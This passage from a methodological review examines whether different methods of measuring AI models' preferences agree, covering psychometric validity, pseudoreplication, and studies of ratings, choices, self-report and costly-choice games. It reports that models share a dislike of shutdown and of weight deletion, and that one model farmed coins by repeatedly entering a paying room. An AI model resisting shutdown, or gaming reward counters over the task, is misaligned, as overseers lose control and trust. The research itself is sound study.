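The researcher can also ask the model to write a paragraph, rather than give a letter or a number, on whether it would rather see the carbon tax or receive the money. A scorer then rates the paragraph from −2 (clearly the money) to +2 (clearly the tax). Suppose the model praises the tax and adds that it has no use for money. One scorer might give +2, and another might give 0 because being unable to spend money is not the same as preferring a tax. The scorer is part of the method because the score depends on who assigns it.

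Using a language model as the scorer makes this cheap but does not remove the problem. When Licht and colleagues had several models rate the same texts, the models often agreed only moderately, even when they came from the same family. Adding more scorers also helps less than it appears to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on language tasks and found that they were worth about two independent judges, because they tended to make mistakes on the same items. A standard formula gives the effective number of judges:

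$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 reduces the effective number to two. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard and does not let model judges score models from their own provider.

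Costly choice, the fifth method, gives an option a consequence for the model within the task, such as lost points or extra work. The researcher can gradually raise the penalty for choosing the tax and record the level at which the model switches to the money.

### Why repeated answers are not new respondents

Campbell and Fiske's correlations were calculated across people, such as the 124 trainee psychologists. A correlation of this kind needs many respondents, and a language model is only one, even if it is asked the same question a thousand times. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares this to one person reading 40 sentences in an experiment, which gives 40 observations but only one participant. Treating the answers as separate participants is an error called pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that replies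 may well be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but that they are not independent in the way different people's answers are.

Correlating two methods across repetitions would give a value near zero even if both measured the preference perfectly. In the score equation, the trait term is the same in every repetition, because the model's preference does not change between calls. Only random error varies, and the error in the seventh rating is unrelated to the error in the seventh pairwise choice.

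*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both parts on rough numerical estimates. Two answers from the same model varied independently around that model's average for a question, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But their errors, measured against the true value, correlated at 0.91 because the average was wrong. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to only 1.65.

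### Four substitutes for a sample of people

**Outcomes within one model.** Correlations can be computed across outcomes instead of across people. If a model's utilities for 373 outcomes, estimated from pairwise choices, correlate with its ratings of the same outcomes, the two methods rank those outcomes similarly. This suits a claim about a single model, and a long list of outcomes makes the estimate precise. But to test discriminant validity, the second trait must now be another property of the same outcomes, such as how likely the model thinks each one is. If preference ratings correlate more strongly with likelihood ratings than with pairwise choices, they are poor evidence of preference. The correlation between methods also depends on which outcomes are included. Adding an asteroid strike, which almost any method will rank last, raises the correlation without showing whether the methods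 agree on closer cases.

Using different models as the subjects is closest to Campbell and Fiske's original design, and it can support the claim that a method tells models apart. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts their criteria to 56 benchmarks by checking whether tests of the same concept rank models more similarly than tests of different concepts do.

The main difficulty is the small number of models. A correlation of 0.5 across 25 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75. That interval assumes the models are independent, but models are trained on overlapping data, and Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. *GYROval* (2026) warns that with 11 to 20 models, a significance test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Unusable answers can also reduce the number of models. *How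 much of a measured AI preference is the model* started with eight but excluded three from its main analysis, including Claude Opus 4.8, because too many of their answers gave no usable score. With so few models, the workflow paper's advice to describe the tested models and not generalise to others seems right.

A researcher can give one model many personas to play and treat each as a respondent. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) created 1,250 response profiles by combining 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. They gave each profile two personality questionnaires and required correlations for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Both questionnaires used ratings, so the methods differed little. The profiles also weren't fully independent, because each biography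 was used in 25 of them. If profiles with the same biography correlated at 0.5, the whole set would be equivalent to about 96 independent respondents.

*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) compared two less similar methods, a personality questionnaire and an analysis of the words that simulated people used to describe themselves. Agreement in such a study is evidence that the model plays its characters consistently. It is weak evidence about what the model prefers when nobody assigns it a character, because the differences between respondents come from the prompts.

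**Training runs.** A researcher can train the same model several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples, and treat each trained copy as a respondent. If two methods agree about which copies favour the carbon tax more, they are detecting real differences between copies that differ only in their seeds, and the conclusion applies to the training recipe as a whole. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied about twice as much between such copies as the usual sampling error would suggest, so a single run may be a poor guide to its recipe.

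The differences between copies can still be too small for the methods' scores to correlate well. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models on political data, with three seeds for each setting, and the typical standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. If the true preference has a standard deviation of 0.03 across copies, and each method adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, two otherwise perfect methods would correlate at only 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0025), or about 0.26. Varying the training data as well as the seed gives a wider spread, and the 2026 study used eleven mixtures of data. However, each extra respondent requires another training run.

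### Agreement that cannot tell two models apart

The choice of respondents can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a researcher measures five outcomes in two models, P and Q, by pairwise choice and by rating, and puts all the scores on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Outcome | P, choices | P, ratings | Q, choices | Q, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| National carbon tax | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
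| Receiving $500,000 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Receiving a kayak | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asteroid strike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choices and ratings correlate at 0.98 across the five outcomes in each model, but the two methods show opposite differences between the models. P favours the carbon tax more than Q does when measured by choices, and less when measured by ratings. P's choices also correlate better with Q's ratings (1.00) than with P's own (0.98). The high correlations come from preferences the models share, such as for less poverty over an asteroid strike, so they don't establish convergent validity for measuring how the models differ.

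*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* attributes 17.9% of the variance in scores to differences between outcomes that all the models and instruments shared, and only 2.7% to differences between models that held across instruments. Across the 15 outcomes, the profiles of the five models in the main analysis correlated with each other at between 0.62 and 0.95. Two methods could therefore agree quite well across outcomes by measuring only what the models have in common.

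A simple check is to subtract each outcome's average across the models, separately for each method, before calculating the correlation. In the example, P then scores +0.5 for the tax and −0.5 for the money when measured by choices, and the reverse when measured by ratings, so the correlation falls from 0.98 to −1. The check matters for preference edits because an edited model and the original will probably rank most outcomes alike whether or not the edit worked.

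## Agreement between methods before any edit

If an edit changes a model's pairwise choices but not its ratings, this is evidence against a real change of preference only if such a change would also have changed the ratings. The best evidence on whether it would comes from unedited models. If two methods rank the same outcomes differently before an edit, there is little reason to expect them to agree about what the edit did.

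Published correlations between methods range from below zero to almost 1. Most of this variation seems to depend on how similar the methods are and whether the calculation includes preferences that all models share.

### One set of outcomes, five instruments

Earlier studies of model preferences disagreed, but they had used different outcomes, models and instruments, so nobody could tell which difference was responsible. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, from August 2026, Jason Hung kept the outcomes and the models fixed and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes all concerned the model's own situation, such as shutdown, deletion of its weights, human oversight, criticism and repetitive work. Hung put each one to eight models, five times through each of five instruments:

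- a forced choice between two described outcomes, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues
- a prediction by the model of which outcome it would choose
- an intensity ramp in numbers, which offers points at the price of some outcome and makes that outcome more intense until the model stops taking the points
- an intensity ramp in words
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another

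The scores came in different units, so Hung put them on a common scale for each model and instrument. The comparison then depends only on the pattern of scores across the 15 outcomes.

The main result compares two variance components. Differences between models that held across instruments had a variance of 0.0279, and differences that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963. The instrument's share is therefore

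$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279}=0.876$$

The instrument accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's. Noise alone would produce some apparent dependence on the instrument, because each instrument estimates a model's preferences imperfectly. To measure this effect, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had the same underlying preferences on all five instruments. The instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8% in these simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. In the real data, the share stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that fitted the verbal ramp badly.

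The remaining 12.4% means that two instruments' measurements of how a model differs from the others would correlate at about 0.12 on average if a researcher repeated every instrument often enough to remove random error.

Averaging over more instruments raises the generalisability coefficient, but slowly. Using ten instruments instead of five would raise it from 0.348 to 0.516, whereas using ten repeats instead of five would raise it only to 0.378. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. This projection assumes that new instruments would differ from one another about as much as the present five do, and five models are a small sample for extrapolating that far.

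Hung also averaged the results over all eight models and correlated the instruments with one another. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal one. The 0.99 is weak evidence of convergence, since a model asked to predict its choice may make the choice and report it. Hung suggests treating the two as one instrument. The low correlations are imprecise because there were only 15 outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.01 correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.52, so forced choice and the numerical ramp could still agree moderately.

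The −0.29 may also reflect a mistake. Hung set up every score so that a higher value meant more willingness to accept the outcome, and predicted that all ten correlations would be positive. Two were negative, both involving the verbal ramp. The published version of that ramp covered only unfavourable outcomes, so Hung had to write the favourable wording, and an error there could have reversed some scores. A complete reversal seems unlikely, because it would mean that the two ramps really correlate at −0.86. Correcting such an error would not change the 0.01 for the numerical ramp.

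Two other limits matter more. The variance analysis covers only five of the eight models, and one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, so its answers on that instrument can barely be ranked. Even so, the share never fell below 81.3% when any one instrument was dropped. Hung designed a behavioural instrument, in which options carry penalties or rewards, but did not build it. The study therefore compares ways of asking and has no evidence about choices that carry penalties.

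The instruments agreed much better about some outcomes than about others. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and keeping memories between conversations. A zero means that no difference between the models was consistent across the instruments, not that the models are indifferent. A researcher who wants to edit a preference and check the result in other formats would do better to start with human oversight than with memory.

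### What all models share

The 87.6% leaves out preferences that all five models share, such as a dislike of shutdown that appears in every model whichever instrument Hung uses. These shared preferences had a variance of 0.1883, which is in neither part of the ratio. The instruments also ordered the outcomes differently from one another in ways that were the same for every model, and these differences had a variance of 0.3124.

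Putting all four components together gives the correlation to expect between two instruments when both measure the same model, again without random error:

$$\frac{0.1883+0.0279}{0.1883+0.0279+0.3124+0.1963}=0.30$$

Two instruments should therefore agree at about 0.30 on how one model ranks the outcomes, but at only 0.12 on how its ranking differs from those of other models. A test of an edit is closer to the second case, because it compares the edited model with the original. Agreement may be higher than 0.12 in such a test, though, because the five models have similar preferences and an edit could create a larger difference than any among them.

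### Ratings, choices and written answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared more familiar methods than Hung's study, which was published the same month. It used 5,144 situations, ranging from everyday conflicts to decisions about deploying AI, and 35 configurations of open-weight models. Twenty were models trained to chat or follow instructions, and fifteen were base models, which have not had that training. Each configuration rated prewritten responses to a situation one at a time, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It also chose between pairs of the same responses, shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing the prewritten ones.

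Software then scored the responses on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include benevolence, security and power. This gave each configuration three rankings of the ten values. Among the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free text, and 0.50 between choices and free text.

Ratings and choices had an advantage in reaching their 0.73 correlation, because both concerned the same prewritten responses, so any mistake the software made in scoring a response affected both rankings alike. Free text did not have this advantage, and the software found no value in 47% of the written answers. Chetvergov and colleagues had also decided in advance that a configuration could support a claim about shared values only if it had usable data for at least 80% of the material in each of the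 four collections of situations, and for at least 80 situations in each. No configuration met this rule, so they treat the three medians as exploratory. For any single model, a rank correlation over ten values must also reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Agreement was weaker still for individual situations. Chetvergov and colleagues measured how similar a model's values were in two formats for the same situation, then subtracted the similarity for randomly paired situations. A result of zero means the two formats match no better on the same situation than on different ones. For ratings and choices, the result ranged from 0.44 to 0.87. For ratings and free text, the median was 0.07, but the result was positive in all 18 configurations they could measure, so there was some connection. Two formats can apparently give similar overall rankings of values without giving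 similar answers to a particular question.

Two further comparisons need no software to identify values. The first tested whether ratings predicted choices, and in ten configurations they did so well enough to meet every criterion of the study. In the median case, the model picked the response it had rated higher 73% of the time, counting a tied rating as half. Guessing would give 50%. The best configuration, Qwen3.6 27B, reached 86%. The second comparison paired each model's written answer with the prewritten responses. All 17 configurations with enough data favoured their own answer, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. Choices and free text may therefore have more in common than the value rankings show. But a model could also favour its own answer because of its style or length rather than the values it expresses.

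The lowest correlation in the study, 0.037 across 14 configurations, was between results from a standard 40-item values questionnaire and those from free text. The questionnaire describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to them, so it differs from the free-text task in subject matter as well as format. The low correlation could be due to either difference or both. *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, cites this result as a reason to use only one format.

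That decision does make the results steadier. *GYROval* gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and varied the topic, the model's role, the language and the randomness of the replies. Under every variation, the order of the models stayed more similar than chance would produce, though some in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. The scores shifted a good deal. The models chose the secular or emancipative option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57.3% of the time when acting as an agent for a user. Researchers comparing an edited model with an unedited one could easily mistake a shift of that size for an effect of training if the two tests assigned different roles.

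*GYROval* also describes work by Meyer and colleagues that may explain why questionnaires do so badly. They gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. These questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to reject the other, and their answers to the two kinds of statement correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. For the models, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers to such response habits, compared with 9% to 16% for people. This method effect leaves little room for the questionnaires to agree with other measures.

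### Weak preferences and forced answers

Some disagreement may arise because a model has no definite preference, so each method produces its own answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues tested this by changing which answers they allowed. They first asked 24 models which value should take priority in every pair drawn from 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They then presented 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the alternative. They used a rating system like the one in chess to turn these results into a second ranking.

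When the models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two value rankings varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and ranked the values using only the non-neutral answers. Agreement rose markedly, and for Llama-3.1-405B the rank correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

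The rise occurs because allowing a neutral answer removes noise. Suppose a model firmly puts truthfulness above creativity but has no view on privacy versus justice. A forced choice records a winner for both pairs, but the second winner is noise. With a neutral option, only the firmer preferences remain, and these are more likely to show up elsewhere. The fall occurs because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, leaving too few decisions to rank 16 values reliably. The near-zero correlations therefore mostly reflect missing data and are poor evidence that the abstract answers and the decisions conflict.

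Agreement did not improve when Mahajan and colleagues added each model's own ranking of the values to its standing instructions and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to their rankings, but many moved further away, including those of every Claude model tested. The original disagreement is therefore unlikely to have occurred only because the rankings were missing from the instructions.

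Forced answers can also hide how much a model values something. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) adapted a water-quality survey that economists had given to American households. They told six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a cleaner river system at a stated annual tax, between $20 and $3,000. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote every time, even when the tax was $3,000. GPT-4o mini did so 87% of the time at that tax.

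In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked four of the models for the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 depending on the scenario, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Both models therefore recommended paying at least $1,350 more than the maximum they had given. The household in the open-ended question was also richer, earning $100,000, and should have been willing to pay more, which makes the conflict worse.

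A habit of answering "yes" could explain the votes, and Alexander and Kling did not check for this by reversing the order of the options. The amounts were also unstable, since letting the model reason before it gave a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did respond to price in their votes, but they were not asked the open-ended question, so it is unknown whether the two formats agree in newer models. The study also measures advice to a household, not what a model prefers for itself. It is relevant here because it shows that a yes-or-no answer and an amount can conflict even when they concern the same policy.

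### Self-description and behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, comes closest to Campbell and Fiske's design. It measured five traits by three methods. The traits are behavioural tendencies, such as caution or wordiness, rather than preferences between outcomes. In the first method, 25 models rated how well 300 statements and scenarios described them, 30 times each. Contreras wrote these items for language models so that a poor result could not be blamed on a questionnaire meant for people. The other two methods used the models' answers to ordinary user requests, which 151 people rated in one method and three language models rated in the other.

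Five traits and three methods give 15 validity values, here calculated across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

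People and model judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but neither agreed much with the models' descriptions of themselves. The questionnaire items for each trait were highly consistent with one another, at 0.93 or more, so unreliable questionnaires cannot explain the disagreement. The human ratings were noisier, but after correcting for this, four of the five correlations between self-descriptions and human ratings were still only −0.18 to 0.26. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, the trait on which people and judges agreed most, at 0.63. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

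Self-report and model judges agreed better on responsiveness, with a correlation of 0.53, but self-report correlated at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same trait. A researcher who had used only self-report and model judges might have considered the questionnaire validated. Both of those methods depend on language models, and Contreras found that the length and formatting of the answers did not explain their agreement. Both may reflect an idea of what a good assistant is like that people do not apply in the same way. With 25 models, the evidence for this is only suggestive.

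The questionnaire also gave inconsistent results across formats. It tested the same traits with direct statements and with short scenarios that offered four possible reactions. The models' ranking on the statements was unrelated to their ranking on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### Why one study finds more agreement

The most favourable results come from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Utility Engineering*. They measured what they call functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as if some experiences were good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything. According to Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, they gave models transcripts of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part. They asked which of two conversations had made the model happier or less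 sad and, separately, how happy a single conversation had made it, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.47 on average, and they agreed more closely in larger, more capable models.

A correlation of 0.47 is respectable. It is slightly above the average validity value of 0.43 in Marsh and colleagues' data on schoolchildren, and far above the correlations of 0.01 between forced choice and the numerical ramp and 0.09 between self-report and human ratings.

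Much of the conflict disappears when the comparisons are lined up by how similar the methods are:

| Methods | Correlated across | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice and self-prediction | 15 outcomes | 0.99 | Hung |
| Numerical and verbal ramps | 15 outcomes | 0.86 | Hung |
| Ratings and choices, same prewritten responses | 10 values | 0.73 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Choices and free text | 10 values | 0.50 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
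| Happiness ratings and choices | conversations | 0.47 | Williams, on Ren and colleagues |
| Ratings and free text | 10 values | 0.43 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Self-report and human ratings | 25 models | 0.09 | Contreras |
| Questionnaire and free text | 10 values | 0.04 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Forced choice and numerical ramp | 15 outcomes | 0.01 | Hung |
| Forced choice and verbal ramp | 15 outcomes | −0.29 | Hung |

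The two questions in *AI Wellbeing* both ask about happiness, concern the same transcripts, and require a single letter or number as an answer. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) points out that two of the project's three key measures rely on self-report or forced choice. Williams adds that a model could give such answers by judging how pleasant a conversation would be for someone, or by playing a happy or unhappy assistant. Either would make the two measures agree. Given this overlap, the agreement of 0.47 is lower than one might expect. The ratings and choices that Chetvergov and colleagues compared agreed more closely.

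The correlations also measure different things. Williams's description suggests that Ren and colleagues correlated the answers across conversations within each model and then averaged over models. That kind of correlation includes everything the models have in common, so the comparable figure from Hung's data is the 0.30 for a single model's ranking, not the 0.12 for what sets that model apart. Contreras's 0.09 measures only whether the methods put the 25 models in the same order.

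Hung's outcomes may also lie closer together than the Center for AI Safety's, and a narrower range lowers correlations even if the methods work equally well. On the project's website, the Center lists average scores from +2.30 for positive personal reflection down to −1.63 for attempts to make a model break its rules, and almost any method would separate those two. Suppose two methods correlate at 0.47, so that preference contributes 0.47 of the variance in each score and everything else contributes 0.53. If the preferences were spread half as widely, their variance would fall to a quarter, and the correlation would drop to 0.1175 / (0.1175 + 0.53), or 0.18. A difference in range could therefore explain much of the gap between the two studies, though nobody has measured the spread of both sets of outcomes on one scale.

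Ren and colleagues have a second argument for a common cause. They searched for inputs that a model would prefer as strongly as possible in forced choices, and the Center for AI Safety reports that these inputs also raised the model's happiness ratings and the positive tone of its replies. This is better evidence than a correlation, because raising one measure also raised the others. But the text they found for one model describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and the hand of a loved one, and those cheerful words alone could make later answers more cheerful. The same explanation may apply to the inputs that were images, some of which look like noise to people, because the models described them as things like kittens and smiling faces.

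*Mind the Gap* only partly supports the finding that agreement rises with capability. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable ones showed better agreement when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract questions (a correlation of 0.58), but not when they were allowed in all questions (−0.04) or in none (−0.20).

Larger models also gave more coherent choices in *AI Wellbeing*, and this alone would raise the correlation between methods. Suppose two methods would correlate at 0.52 without random error, whatever the model's size. If each method has a reliability of 0.5 in small models and 0.9 in large ones, the observed correlation would rise from 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26 to 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.47, even though the underlying correlation is the same. Capability is also not enough to ensure agreement. Hung's five models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, and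 the instruments still disagreed about most of the differences between the models.

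## Costly choices and behaviour as a method

Most of the methods compared so far ask a model questions, and its answers have no consequences. Economists distrust such answers from people, because someone who tells a survey that they would pay for a cleaner river may refuse when asked for the money. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to research on language models. Costly choices are meant to address this objection.

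### What a model can give up

A person who pays $50 has $50 less for other things. A language model has no bank account, does not get tired and usually keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so researchers have to create something for it to lose. They have used four designs:

- **Described costs:** the prompt states that an option brings pain, shutdown or fewer points, and nothing else happens.
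- **Costs inside an environment:** the model acts over many steps, and software deducts coins that it could have spent later.
- **Doing the chosen task:** the model has to carry out whichever task it picks.
- **Effort:** a preferred outcome depends on how good the model's work is, and the researcher measures the work.

In the effort design the model never chooses between outcomes. Its preference has to show in how well it works.

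### Described costs

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told the models to maximise points, but added that picking 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain. The researchers varied the pain's intensity from 1 to 10, or through eight descriptions from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times. In a second experiment, they attached pleasure to picking 2 instead.

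They then fitted a curve to the choices:

$$P(3)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x)}}$$

Here *x* is the intensity of the pain, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are fitted numbers. The model picks 3 half the time when *x* equals $-\beta_0/\beta_1$, which is its switch point. For GPT-4o on the numerical pain scale, $\beta_1$ was −1.61, so each extra point of pain cut the odds of picking 3 to a fifth of their previous value. If the switch point were 5, the model would pick 3 in 83% of trials at intensity 4 and in 17% at intensity 6. A switch point is useful for testing an edit because it measures the strength of the preference. If training made a model dislike something more, the switch point should move.

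Four of the nine models (Command R+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) switched in at least one version. Only Command R+ switched for both pain and pleasure on both scales. GPT-4o traded points against pain when the pain was described in numbers but not when it was described in words, which is a method effect within a costly-choice test. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it did not rank the words by intensity as the researchers intended.

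It is also unclear what the models were giving up. With no pain or pleasure on offer, all nine picked 3 in all 50 runs, and Keeling and colleagues take this to show that points motivated them. But the prompt had told the models to maximise points, so they may just have been following instructions. In that case, the switch point measures how bad a described pain must be before a model disobeys an instruction. An edit that made the model less obedient would move the switch point without changing how much the model dislikes pain.

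Safety training may also interfere. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play because it would not encourage self-harm. Keeling and colleagues note that such training could hide an underlying graded response. They also say a model could represent how pain motivates people, and use that knowledge to play the game, without itself being motivated by pain.

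Other studies have replaced pain with penalties specific to AI systems. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 game by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck in which earning the most points could bring a penalty such as shutdown. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that most of the models in that study lacked a unified set of preferences. Hung's numerical ramp, which hardly correlated with forced choice, relies on the same kind of trade-off. In all these games the model receives neither the points nor the penalty, so its choices seem closer to answers to a detailed hypothetical question than to behaviour.

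### Costs inside an environment

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave three Claude models a virtual environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters. They had first asked each model what it would most like to talk about, and filled one room with letters on those topics. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The model could move between rooms, wait, or read a letter, and it replied to each letter it read.

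In some sessions the researchers introduced prices after the model had read four letters. Entering the room with its favourite topics now cost 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms cost 10 each, and the criticism room cost 2, out of a budget of 200. In other sessions, entry paid coins instead: 2 for the favourite topics, 10 for the coding and repetitive rooms, and 20 for the criticism. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table gives the average share of letters that came from the favourite-topic room, which would be 25% if a model read evenly:

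| Model | No coins | Entry costs coins | Entry pays coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

The results without coins are good evidence of convergence for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, because naming a topic and walking to a room are very different ways to measure a preference. For Sonnet 3.7, the two methods did not agree.

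The other columns are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share near 25% still indicates a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest, since people buy less of a good as its price rises. This argument only works if coins matter to the model. The researchers list as a limitation that they never told the models what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot. The budget also hardly constrained the choices. Opus 4 ended with between 128 and 198 coins in the eight sessions with a recorded balance, so it never had to give up one room to afford another. Models also paid per entry rather than per letter, so 20 coins gave access to all 20 letters.

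When entry earned coins, Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 per session, largely by walking in and out of the criticism room. It might value coins more than its favourite topics, or it might treat any rising counter as the goal of the task. Smaller changes are also uncertain because each condition had only ten sessions. Opus 4's share fell from 42% to 33% when entry earned coins, but the 95% interval based on the session-by-session figures runs from a 23-point fall to a 5-point rise.

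### Having to do the chosen task

Wang and colleagues use work as the consequence of a choice, instead of an invented currency. They gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between two tasks. Each model had to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then do that task. They compare this with economic experiments in which people receive what they choose, and so have a reason to choose honestly.

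In one experiment, models chose between a short and a double-length version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When output length was the same, models usually picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models. Comparing at equal length matters because a general tendency to write less would favour the short version of both kinds of task.

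Another experiment had models choose which of two questions to answer, with questions drawn from ten categories. Nine categories came from Quora. For the tenth, called leisure, the researchers let models write about anything they wanted and then constructed questions that would produce similar texts. Nearly every model favoured the leisure questions over all the others. This suggests that models favour the same things in free writing as in forced choices. But people wrote the Quora questions, while software based on a language model wrote the leisure ones. Since the models also preferred well-written questions, style may explain part of the result.

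The last experiment used professional tasks from the benchmark GDPval. The researchers stopped each reply after 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose. Models agreed less with one another about these tasks than about questions. The typical correlation between two models' preferences was 0.5 to 0.6 across economic sectors, compared with 0.79 across question categories.

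Nobody knows whether extra work is a loss to a language model. A model's avoidance of tedious tasks is some evidence that it is, because training often rewards models for doing them. But the model could also be imitating people, who would make the same choice. Repeating the experiment without requiring the model to do the task it picks would show how much that requirement affects its choice.

Requiring the model to do the task it chooses doesn't remove the format problem either. The model still chooses between two options, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for large position biases in several models. Suppose an edit taught a model to pick environmental options only in A-or-B questions. The model would pick the environmental task on the first line and then carry it out, as models usually do once they have started. The edit would pass this test even though it changed the model's choices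 only in that format.

### Effort for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured seven models' preferences with pairwise choices, using the same Thurstonian method as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes concerned policies and saving the lives of animals or of people of various nationalities and religions. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were consistent by the usual standard.

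The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided which piece was better.

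If preferences motivated the models, work done for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. It won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). No combination of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A result like this could mean that preferences have no effect on the work, or that the test cannot detect better work. A positive control separates these explanations. It is an added condition in which the researcher has good reason to expect an effect, so that a failure to find one would expose a faulty test. Zhou and Ackerman used a direct instruction to make a strong effort. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, including a single charitable outcome. The results were very different:

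| Comparison | Side counted | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
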